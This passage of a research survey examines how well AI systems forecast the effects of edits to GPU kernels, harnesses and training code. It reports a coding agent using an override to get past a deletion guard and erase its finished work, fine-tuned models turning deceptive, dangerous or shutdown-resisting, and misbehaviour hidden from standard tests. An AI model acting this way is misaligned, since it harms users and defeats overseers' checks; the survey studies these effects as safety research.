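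The study also left out a kernel whose operation count was not fixed. Its threads update shared data and retry when they collide, so the count depends on how often collisions happen. With the same source code and input, the count differed by 37% between GPUs. Leaving the kernel out was reasonable for a test of estimates, but a self-modifying agent might have to edit code like this.

### The coarse class and a simple baseline

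The models were much better at predicting a kernel's class than at predicting the number. When they had the compiled instructions, their estimates put the kernel in the right class in 78% to 92% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the three, got the class right but the number wrong in 60% of its attempts.

A high score is less impressive if a simple rule can nearly match it. Bolet and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the code and picks the more common class for each GPU and number precision. The rule was right in 73.2% of cases, and the weakest model beat it by only about 5 points. The models' lead over a fair version of the rule would probably be larger, because Bolet and colleagues chose the rule's answers using the same cases they then scored it on.

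Most cases were also easy to classify, because 109 of the 179 were more than a factor of four from the balance point. For the 40 cases within a factor of two of that point, GPT-5.6 Sol got 42.5% right from source code (worse than a coin toss) and 79.5% right with the compiled instructions.

An agent can partly tell which of these forecasts to trust. When the estimated intensity was more than a factor of four from the balance point, as in about half of all attempts, the predicted class was right 94% to 98% of the time. Asking the same model repeatedly is a poorer check on the intensity estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's five estimates agreed closely in 51 cases, but all five were close to the measured value in only 28 of them and all five were wrong in the other 23.

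Giving the models a sandbox with tools but no GPU raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of close intensity estimates from 32.4% to 38.9%, at 3.6 times the cost. In some attempts, the model wrote its own cache simulator. The other two models did not clearly improve, and Gemini 3.7 Flash often ran out of steps, so it returned a usable answer in only 64% of attempts.

Even a perfect intensity estimate gives only an upper limit on speed. A kernel can run well below that limit, for example if its threads spend time waiting for each other.

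### Forecasting relative speed in eight bins

To choose between two versions of a kernel, an agent only needs to know which is faster and roughly by how much. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, therefore asked language models to predict a ratio:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{running time of the reference kernel}}{\text{running time of the new kernel}}$$

Khan and colleagues consider it intractable to predict a time in seconds from source code, because that would require modelling the compiler, the caches, the scheduling and the delay in starting each kernel. Comparing two kernels that do the same job on the same GPU avoids some of this modelling. The model assigns probabilities to eight bins of relative speed, from at least four times slower to more than four times faster. Speedups of 2.1 and 3 fall in the same bin because the researchers doubt that anyone can reliably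 tell the two apart without running the code.

The test set had 480 kernels for six tasks, all measured on A100s. The researchers calculated each kernel's expected speedup by multiplying the probability of each bin by a typical speedup for that bin and adding the results. They then ranked the kernels by expected speedup and compared the fastest kernel near the top of the ranking with the fastest in the whole set. If the fastest kernel in the set has a speedup of 5, and the fastest among the top 10% has a speedup of 4.5, measuring only that 10% recovers 90% of the available speedup. The table shows the average share recovered over five cutoffs, from the top 1% to the top 50%. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of forecasts that named the right bin.

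| Model | Speedup recovered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 62 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 48 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83% | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 80% | 40 points |

The four models rank in exactly the opposite order on the two measures, so the one that recovers the most speedup has the worst calibration. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the two results are compatible, because a ranking is useful if the fast kernels come out near the top, whatever confidence the model states. If Gemini 3 Flash's calibration gap is mostly overconfidence, it named the right bin at most 38% of the time, yet its forecast speedups were off by only 0.42 on average. A search can use such forecasts to choose which kernels to measure, but an agent can't rely on the model's confidence to decide when to skip measuring.

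The 93% figure also overstates how good the ranking is. With a budget of 50%, a random choice would include the fastest kernel half the time. The test set is spread roughly evenly over the eight bins, so it contains many kernels that are several times faster or slower than the reference, and such large differences are easier to rank than small ones.

In one failed prediction, a new kernel replaced a general PyTorch function for multiplying tables of numbers with a more specific one. GPT-OSS-20B assumed that the general function was slow and chose the highest bin, a speedup of more than 4. The measured speedup was 1.02, because PyTorch uses the same library routine for both functions. Thimmaiah and colleagues found similar mistakes in predictions of program output, where a familiar association interfered with working out what the code does.

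### What reinforcement learning changed

Khan and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the reasoning that earns the most reward. They compared three rewards. The first depended only on whether the model named the right bin. The second added a term based on Brier loss, and the third added a similar term that penalizes near misses less than distant ones.

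| Reward | Change in speedup recovered (points) | Change in calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin only | −1.3 | −3.1 |
| Right bin and Brier loss | +2.1 | −10.6 |
| Right bin and credit for near misses | −1.1 | −2.5 |

Adding Brier loss gave the best result on both measures. It also made confidence more informative, because forecasts with higher confidence nearly always had smaller errors. Rewarding only the right bin made confidence less informative and left the model confident about some kernels that it got badly wrong.

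The improvement in calibration is much larger than the variation between repeated tests, which was about 1 point for the untrained model. The 2.1-point gain in speedup recovered is less certain, because that score varied by almost 4 points. After the best training, the calibration error was still about 34 points. All three rewards also made the predicted speedups slightly less accurate on average.

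### Using the forecasts in a real search

The more practical test was a search for faster kernels on the same six tasks. In the ordinary search, Gemini 3 Flash proposed edits to existing kernels, and every result was measured on the GPU. In the other search, it proposed four times as many edits, but only the quarter that the Brier-trained model ranked highest were measured, so both searches used the same number of GPU measurements.

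The search with forecasts found a faster kernel than the ordinary search on three of the six tasks and did about equally well on one. On the other two, the ordinary search did better by about 5% and 7%. Khan and colleagues write in their summary that forecasting helped on "most tasks", but it helped on only half. They point out that on the two tasks where it did worse, the first few kernels were already close to the best, which left little room for improvement.

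Using the forecasts also required the model to write four times as many kernels. A forecast took about 15 seconds, not much less than the 20 seconds needed to compile, check and time a kernel written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPUs. For kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's own language, those steps took about 153 seconds, so a forecast saved much more time. One GPU can also produce many forecasts at once, but it has to time kernels one by one because other work would disturb the measurements.

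A self-modifying agent usually has to forecast the effect of a single edit to its current code, which proved harder. Khan and colleagues collected 1,347 pairs of kernels, each consisting of a kernel and an edited version of it. Only 9% of the edits made the kernel at least 1.25 times as fast. When the best model ranked the edits by how likely they were to achieve this speedup, its average precision was 20%, about twice what a random order would give. For the 3% of edits that at least doubled the speed, its average precision was 31%. The forecasts can help decide which edits to measure first, but most of the edits they pick out will not produce the predicted speedup.

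All these kernels had already compiled and passed a check of their output. An agent's new edit may not compile, or may produce the wrong output, and the speed forecasts don't cover that risk.

### A predictor trained on nearly a million kernels

In *Omniwise*, Wang, Awad and colleagues (2025) report much higher accuracy from a much smaller model. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight version of Llama on about 955,000 kernels, using measurements from two AMD GPUs. Given a kernel's source code and compiler settings, the model predicts how often the caches will hold the needed data, how fast data will move and how many operations the GPU will do per second. More than 90% of its predictions were within 10% of the measured value.

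By comparison, the untrained models in Bolet's study were within a factor of 1.2 less than a third of the time. Training on measurements from the target hardware probably explains part of the difference, but the tests also differed. Omniwise's 4,000 test kernels came from the same pool as its training kernels. A simple generator wrote some of the kernels in that pool, GPT-4o wrote others, and the researchers added more by renaming variables and changing compiler settings. No kernel was in both sets, but a test kernel could closely resemble one from training. All the kernels also worked on large amounts of data, and Wang and colleagues warn that some predictions won't apply to smaller problems.

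The scale of the answers may also have made some predictions easier. Omniwise gives each value as a fraction of a fixed maximum, to three decimal places. For arithmetic intensity at main memory, the maximum is 2,048 operations per byte, so one step is about 2 operations per byte. The smoothing kernel's two intensities, 0.375 and 0.1875, would both round to 0.000, even though the second means twice as much traffic. For this measure, 98.2% of predictions were within 2% of the right value, and exactly the same share were within 10%. That is what one would expect if nearly every prediction either matched the rounded value or missed it by at least a whole step.

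An agent could use a trained predictor like this for many small edits to familiar kinds of kernel. The predictor would need new measurements for each new GPU, and it would be least reliable for edits unlike anything in its training data, which may be the ones that produce the largest speedups.

### When the measurement depends on the setup

A forecast of speed can also look wrong because the measurement is misleading. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) timed a short loop on an ordinary processor while changing the length of an environment variable, which is text that the operating system passes to every program. The loop never used the variable, but its running time often changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

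The operating system puts these variables in memory ahead of the program's working data. A longer variable shifts that data to different addresses, which can affect how well the processor's caches and other internal optimizations handle it. Joining compiled files into one program in a different order has a similar effect, because it moves the code and data.

Such shifts can change whether an edit appears to speed up or slow down a program. Mytkowicz and colleagues compared two levels of compiler optimization on a set of standard test programs. For one program, the higher level appeared to cause anything from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup, depending only on the order of the files. Repeating the test in the same setup doesn't reveal the problem, because the result is the same each time. They instead ran the program in 484 setups, with different file orders and variable sizes, and found an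 average speedup of 0.7%, give or take 0.3 percentage points.

They also tested explanations by changing one thing at a time. When they fixed the starting address of the working data, the variable's length stopped affecting the comparison for all but one program. That program copied the variables into another part of memory, which shifted data there too.

These tests used ordinary processors, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to GPUs. But an agent that edits its own harness, which runs on an ordinary processor, could easily make this mistake. Adding a function moves other code to new addresses, so a measured gain of 3% may come from the move and disappear after the next edit. The agent can guard against this by timing both versions in many setups and comparing the averages. A forecaster should predict these averages too, since a correct forecast could look wrong when checked against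 a single measurement.

### Faster sums with different answers

Edits that speed up a kernel can also change its output slightly, because computers round floating-point numbers. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 in this format has no effect. The order of a sum then matters:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

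A common way to speed up a long sum is to give each thread a part of it and then combine the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. Compilers normally keep the order the programmer wrote, but some settings, such as `-ffast-math`, allow them to change it. Wang and colleagues used `-ffast-math`, among other settings, for Omniwise's training data.

Sometimes the order of the additions isn't fixed. In an example kernel from that data, every thread adds its number directly to a shared total, in whichever order the threads reach it. Two runs of the same program on the same input can therefore give slightly different totals, so no forecaster can predict the exact output from the source code and input alone.

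Tests of new kernels therefore accept small differences. Khan and colleagues allowed a relative difference of 0.1% to 2%, depending on the task, plus a small absolute difference. Requiring identical output would reject many good kernels, but passing a test with this tolerance doesn't prove that two kernels are equivalent. If a self-modifying system replaces a kernel many times and compares each version only with the one before, small differences that pass every test could add up. Comparing every new version with the original would prevent this.

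### How AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses Google's Gemini language models to improve programs, has sped up code used to train Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This comes close to a system improving the code that trains it. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel used in many language models, by up to 32.5%.

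AlphaEvolve established these gains by running the code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that language models propose changes to a program, the system compiles each new version, and evaluators score it. The system adds only correct, high-scoring programs to the pool it draws on for its next attempts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve achieved the 23% gain through this automatic feedback, without any description of the hardware. Alexander Novikov, a DeepMind researcher, told VentureBeat that the improvement was in the kernel's "practical running time" (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*).

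The improved part of the kernel determines how a large multiplication is divided into smaller blocks, called tiles. A larger tile reduces memory traffic by letting the chip use each number more often before discarding it, but traffic rises again if the tile is too large for the chip's fast memory. The best size therefore depends on the same cache behaviour that was hardest for the models in Bolet's study to estimate. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system at Meta, reports that engineers may see in principle which operations to combine, but finding the exact tile sizes takes extensive trial and error. Meta's system automates those trials by running the candidates.

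To predict how much training time a faster kernel will save, an agent needs to know the kernel's share of total training time as well as its new speed. In the Gemini example, a kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. For that to save 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time before the change.

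## Forecasting behaviour that comes from training

A faster kernel changes what a model learns only slightly, through rounding differences. Engineers make most other edits to training code to change what the model learns, and the result can be only partly predicted by reading the code.

At each step, the training code adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the model's error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

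Here *w* is one weight, *g* is the rate at which the error rises as *w* increases, and *η* is the learning rate, a number in the code. Suppose a model has a single weight and its error is (*w* − 3)². Then *g* is 2(*w* − 3), and each step multiplies *w* − 3 by 1 − 2*η*. If *η* is 0.4, each step shrinks the distance between *w* and 3 to a fifth, and training soon finds the best weight. If *η* is 1.1, each step increases the distance by a fifth, and training fails. A reader can work out both results from the code.

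A language model has billions of weights, and each training update to a weight depends on all the other weights and on the training examples. No simple formula gives the final weights, so the usual way to find them is to run the training. Even somebody who had the final weights would have to run the model to see how it behaves. Forecasting the effect of an edit to the training code therefore requires predicting both how the edit will change the weights and how the new weights will change the model's behaviour.

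### Predicting one's own next answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied whether a trained model can predict its own answers, which involves only the step from weights to behaviour.

Given the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", a model might answer "Togo". The researchers asked the model to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character, which is "o" in this case. They didn't ask it to predict the whole answer, because it could do so by simply answering the prompt. They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

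At first, the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on six sets of prompts not used in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The examples might simply have taught each model some facts about its habits, which any other model could learn too. To check this, Binder and colleagues trained a different model on the same facts. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

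| Model whose answers are predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6 | 34.9 (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

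The self-trained models were also better calibrated. If a model would answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should forecast a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a test of this, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between forecast and behaviour from 23.0 to 8.7. Another model trained on the same examples had a gap of 21.3. The examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, not the probabilities of different answers.

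In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour and checked whether its self-predictions changed too. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour. This also changed its answers to prompts outside the new training data, and on those prompts its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

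That would be useful to a system that changes its own weights, because it wouldn't have to relearn how to predict itself after every change. But the model made these predictions after the fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that the old model could have predicted the change. The new model was still wrong almost two times in three.

### Self-knowledge or a quick run of the same weights

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and then pick out the "u" in its later ones. If so, it predicts its behaviour by doing most of the computation that produces it. The model would have an ability that another model lacks, but it wouldn't need any stored knowledge about itself.

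Simulation would also explain why the models had trouble predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model can produce "Fuji" in one pass through its layers, but a story takes hundreds of passes, each of which depends on the words before it, and the model had to predict the name without writing any of them. If it could write first, it could get the name right by producing the story, but that would amount to running the program. As with Lloyd's deciders, a system that predicts itself by simulation saves little or no time.

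The trained models also failed to detect biases in their own answers and did not consistently improve on broader tests, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Some researchers doubt that models' advantage in predicting themselves reflects introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training may make one of two models better at predicting itself, even without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a related finding that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and every model is most similar to itself. It interprets the evidence as showing that models do predict themselves better, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but says nobody has shown that they are aware of how they process a prompt.

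Later experiments have given conflicting results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, though the ability doesn't easily carry over to other models or tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps a second model predict what the first will do next. The first model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

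By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how they and each other would respond to altered prompts. Each model predicted the other's responses as well as the other predicted its own. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although one pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared twelve models and found that more capable ones were no better at describing how they behave across different situations.

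These results may be compatible, because the tasks differ. A model can simulate one short answer in a single pass, but it can't simulate its behaviour across many situations that way. Either way, the important limit for self-modification is that a model can only simulate its current weights.

### Forecasting which research idea will work

When an AI system predicts the effect of a change to its training, the new weights don't exist yet, so it has to rely on what it knows about similar changes and what it can learn about the data.

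*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ideas from conference papers. A model read descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and predicted which would win on more of the tests in the paper. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized the result. The researchers asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the forecast as wrong if the two answers picked different methods. Under this rule, guessing at random each time would score 25% on average, while making one random guess and repeating it for both orders would score 50%.

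GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% even with a tool that found and summarized related papers, and 77.0% after fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 from 45.0% to just 53.7%, which suggests that the examples help only a model with substantial prior knowledge of the field. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found large benefits from tuning, with small tuned models matching or beating frontier models at comparing ideas.

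Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers, in panels of five, to judge 45 difficult pairs in their own fields. The panels' majority votes were right on 22 pairs, and the tuned system was right on 29. The best researchers on each topic were right on 27 in total, but this overstates their ability because they were selected by their results on the same pairs. The system's lead is uncertain with so few pairs, but the experts' score shows that the task is hard for people too.

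The tuned system's accuracy was 63.6% on unpublished ideas. These forecasts are closer to the ones a self-modifying agent needs to make, because nobody has filtered the agent's ideas for publication either.

### Forecasting the score of a code change

A description of an idea leaves out details that can decide whether the idea works. Zheng and colleagues had models compare complete programs instead. Without special training, DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved the 61.5% accuracy mentioned earlier, and GPT-5.1 scored 58.8%. A rule that always picks the more complex solution scored 50.8%.

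Accuracy also depended on what the model could read. It was 56.7% with only the task description and the code. Adding a written report on the training data raised it to 61.3%, while adding a report on unrelated data gave 56.8%. So the result depends partly on the data, which an agent that reads only the code would miss.

An agent usually has more than two options, and forecasts get worse as the number of options grows. When the model ranked a longer list of solutions, it put the best one first only 31.1% of the time. The correlation between its ranking and the true one was about 0.23, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

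The newest models do better, at least on small problems. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) started from working solutions to eight past machine-learning competitions. Three language models proposed and implemented changes, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from the code, its current score and the exact edit. None had been trained for the task. After dropping failed runs, the researchers had 269 changes to compare.

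Competitions use different scoring scales, so the researchers divided each change in score by σ, the typical spread of changes in that competition. Some examples show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Change to the code | Actual effect (σ) | Opus 5.5's forecast | Kimi K3's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore common English words when identifying an author | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.05 |
| Add distances to three airports when predicting taxi fares | +0.43 | +0.18 | +0.36 |
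| Penalize large weights ten times as strongly when identifying dog breeds | +1.00 | −1.29 | −0.17 |

The dog-breed edit changes 0.3 to 0.03 in the line that trains a simple classifier, whose weights are the starting point for further training. GPT-6 Astra proposed the edit as one that would lower the score, and Opus 5.5 forecast a large drop, but the score rose. Both models could read the whole program, but neither predicted how a different starting point would affect the later training.

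Over all the changes, the forecasts were much better than this example. *R*² is the share of the variation that actual and predicted changes have in common, from 0 to 1:

| Model | *R*² | Right direction | Predicted change per 1σ of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25σ |
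| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21σ |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the last column that every model underestimates large changes. That is true of changes one already knows to be large, but it can mislead an agent that has only the forecast. A forecaster with incomplete information should predict less extreme changes than those that occur, just as a weather forecaster seldom predicts a record. What the agent needs to know is how large the actual change tends to be for a given forecast. Dividing *R*² by the figure in the last column gives this:

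$$\frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

When Opus 5.5's forecast was 1σ higher, the actual change was only about 0.80σ higher on average. For the other models, it was about 0.6σ to 0.7σ higher. An agent should therefore reduce these forecasts slightly, even though they underestimate the largest changes.

The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas, which removes one worry about agents that judge their own edits. But asking a model for an improvement did not reliably produce one. The score rose with 88% of the ideas Fable 5.1 proposed as improvements, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's.

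Each change ran only once, so some of the forecast errors may come from noise in training. The runs also had to finish within 15 minutes, and none trained a language model. A system that edits its own training code would have to forecast the results of far larger runs.

### Using records and partial runs

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) includes larger experiments, which produced over 2,600 results from training and running language models and took more than 171,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. Giving a forecaster lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between its ranking of new changes and the true ranking by 0.27. This could help more than switching models or letting the forecaster reason for longer. An agent that keeps good records of its past edits may therefore forecast better without any change to its weights.

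Forecasts can also draw on the start of the run itself. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with their settings and excerpts of their code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. They scored each forecaster by how much it reduced error compared with repeating the last value, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. On smooth curves of training error, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 for a curve-fitting method given only the numbers. On the noisier rewards from reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13.

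Knowledge of the code helped most when the early curve couldn't show the effect of a change. In one set of runs, a code change acted only after the visible first 20% of the curve. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each put all 36 pairs of runs in the right order, while picking whichever run was ahead at that point was right for 46% of pairs. Because the runs are all related, the models may not do as well on other kinds of edit.

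No method could reliably predict which runs would fail. An agent could still save computation by stopping runs that look unpromising, but Zhao and colleagues give it no reason to assume that a run that starts normally will end well.

### Side effects nobody asked about

A model that predicts its own next answer already has the weights that will produce that answer. A forecaster that compares two training edits doesn't have the weights that training will produce, but it knows which score to predict. To predict an unexpected side effect, the forecaster also has to think of the behaviour itself, because nobody has asked about it.

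Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that one of these models praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. None of this behaviour was in the training examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

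Someone who was asked beforehand whether this training would make the model's code less secure would have correctly said yes, but missed the most important effect. Reading the code in the examples wouldn't have been enough to predict that effect either. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't appear when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, or when the code was secure.

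The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates depend on the training setup, the judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. A forecast has to specify all of these before anyone can score it.

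In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared how the original model internally represents the training data and various test prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the model's answers tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This distance helps predict which prompts will produce harmful answers, but someone must first decide to look for them.

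### Predicting a named side effect

Forecasting is hard even with a list of behaviours to check. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster saw examples from a dataset and a description of the model, then gave the probability that training would clearly increase one of these behaviours. On a test with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

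The researchers also asked each model to forecast how the training would change its own behaviour. The forecasts did worse than chance. Any advantage a model has in predicting its present answers didn't help these models predict the effects of new training.

Chen, Lee and colleagues then built a specialised forecaster. One language model searches the dataset for harmful patterns, and another rates how strongly and broadly those patterns push a model towards bad behaviour. A simple formula, fitted to earlier results, combines these ratings with how often the behaviour increased in past training and how often the model showed it before training. The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test, which used datasets it hadn't seen and more capable models than those it had learned from.

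The special forecaster's Brier loss on the full test was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were increases, so always predicting a 22% chance of an increase would give a loss of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.172. The forecaster's loss was roughly a fifth lower. It could help decide which datasets to examine more closely, but it would miss too many increases to be the sole basis for a safety gate.

A forecast can also identify a side effect but underestimate it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a check that took 449 seconds on a task where training took 2,519 seconds. In a case where searches for suspicious words and meanings found nothing, the check predicted that a hidden behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but the rate after training was 63.4%.

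*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for more such cases, in which ordinary-looking training data causes behaviour unrelated to its subject. The search found 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. The paper also cites a commercial case in which data for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered only after release.

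On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers identified a behaviour produced by training 63% of the time, and a frontier language model did so 86% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the forecasters had very few options to choose from. An agent that inspects its own training data has no such list, so the 86% is weak evidence of whether it would think of the right behaviour unprompted.

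Testing the trained model can miss the behaviour too. *Conditional misalignment* examined common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as adding harmless examples to the training data. The treated models behaved well on standard tests, but some still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. Standard tests could therefore seem to confirm a forecast that the remedy would work, even if the forecast was wrong.

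## Agentic Harness Engineering: an agent that states what each edit will fix and break

An agent that edits its own harness usually has a fixed set of test tasks, so it can predict which of them an edit will affect. Lin and colleagues built these predictions into Agentic Harness Engineering, a system they described in April 2026. With every edit, an agent lists the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. The system checks both lists against the next round of test results and reverts edits that failed.

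The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 jobs, such as recovering a damaged database or setting up a web server, that an agent does by typing commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 serves as the coding agent that attempts the tasks, the debugging agent that reads the records of those attempts and explains the failures, and the editing agent that changes the harness. The first harness has a short system prompt and a single tool, which runs commands.

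The editing agent can write only to the harness's folder. It can't switch to a stronger model or give the coding agent a larger reasoning budget, either of which could raise the score without improving the harness.

### One round, step by step

1. The coding agent attempts each of the 89 tasks twice, with an hour for each attempt and a fresh sandbox every time.
2. The system compares the results with those of the previous round and checks them against the lists that came with the last edits. It reverts the edits that fail this check.
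3. The debugging agent writes a report on each task and a summary of them all.
4. The editing agent reads the summary, the reports and the verdicts on its earlier edits, and then makes new edits. For each one, it records the failure it is responding to, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks at risk.
5. The system saves each edit separately, so that it can undo one without losing the others.

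For example, one task asks the agent to write a program that draws a scene and saves the picture to a file. In both attempts in the fourth round, the agent produced the right picture and checked it, but then deleted the file while tidying up. The editing agent responded with two edits, which were tested in the fifth round. The first added instructions to leave a result alone once it has passed a final check. The second added a guard to the command tool that records the files named in a successful check and blocks later commands that would delete them.

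The editing agent expected these edits to fix four tasks:

| Task | Result in the fifth round |
|---|---|
| Drawing a scene | Rose from 0 of 2 attempts to 2 of 2 |
| Program that is valid in both Rust and C | Recovered |
| Editing a large text file | Recovered |
| Setting up a web server | Recovered only partly |

The web server task exposed a gap in the guard. To allow legitimate deletions, the editing agent had let the coding agent override the guard by adding a word to a command. In the seventh round, the coding agent got the web server working, confirmed that it worked, and then used the override to delete the page it had just published, to leave things clean for grading. The editing agent had correctly predicted what the guard would block, but not how the coding agent would use the override. It later made such deletions impossible, and both attempts at the task passed in the eighth round.

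The editing agent did not predict some of the fixes. An early edit added eight general rules to the system prompt, including one to check a result the way the task's own tests would. The agent listed 14 tasks it expected this edit to fix. A database recovery task wasn't on the list, but it went from passing one of two attempts to passing both, and it passed both in every later round.

### The score and the forecasts

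Over ten rounds, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, or from 124 of 178 attempts to 137. Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, scored 71.9%. The score also fell during the run, from 75.8% to 73.0% by the seventh round. The final score was the highest of the run, and because the scores are noisy, luck probably explains part of it.

Lin and colleagues scored the forecasts over nine rounds by precision (how many forecasts came true) and recall (how many actual changes the agent had forecast):

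| Forecast | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted 43 regressions, of which 5 occurred. Another 40 occurred that it had not predicted, so it predicted 5 of the 45 actual regressions.

The chance figures also give rough counts for the fixes. If an agent listed tasks at random, its precision would on average equal the share of all tasks that get fixed, and its recall would equal the share of tasks it listed. Nine rounds of 89 tasks make 801 opportunities, so a chance precision of 6.5% implies about 52 fixes, and a chance recall of 10.6% implies about 85 forecasts of fixes. About 28 of those came true. The same calculation for regressions gives 45 regressions and 43 forecasts, which matches the published counts.

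In a typical round, the agent named nine or ten tasks that it expected to fix. About three of them improved, and so did about three that it had not expected to fix. It also named about five tasks at risk, and about five tasks got worse, but they were nearly always different ones.

The edits produced about 52 fixes and 45 regressions, so the regressions cancelled most of the progress. The difference of about seven tasks is close to the overall gain of 7.3 percentage points, or six or seven tasks.

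The share of predicted fixes that came true also varied from almost none in some rounds to almost all in others. For regressions, precision and recall stayed below 25% in most rounds. An agent's average record is therefore a poor guide to how far it should trust its latest predictions.

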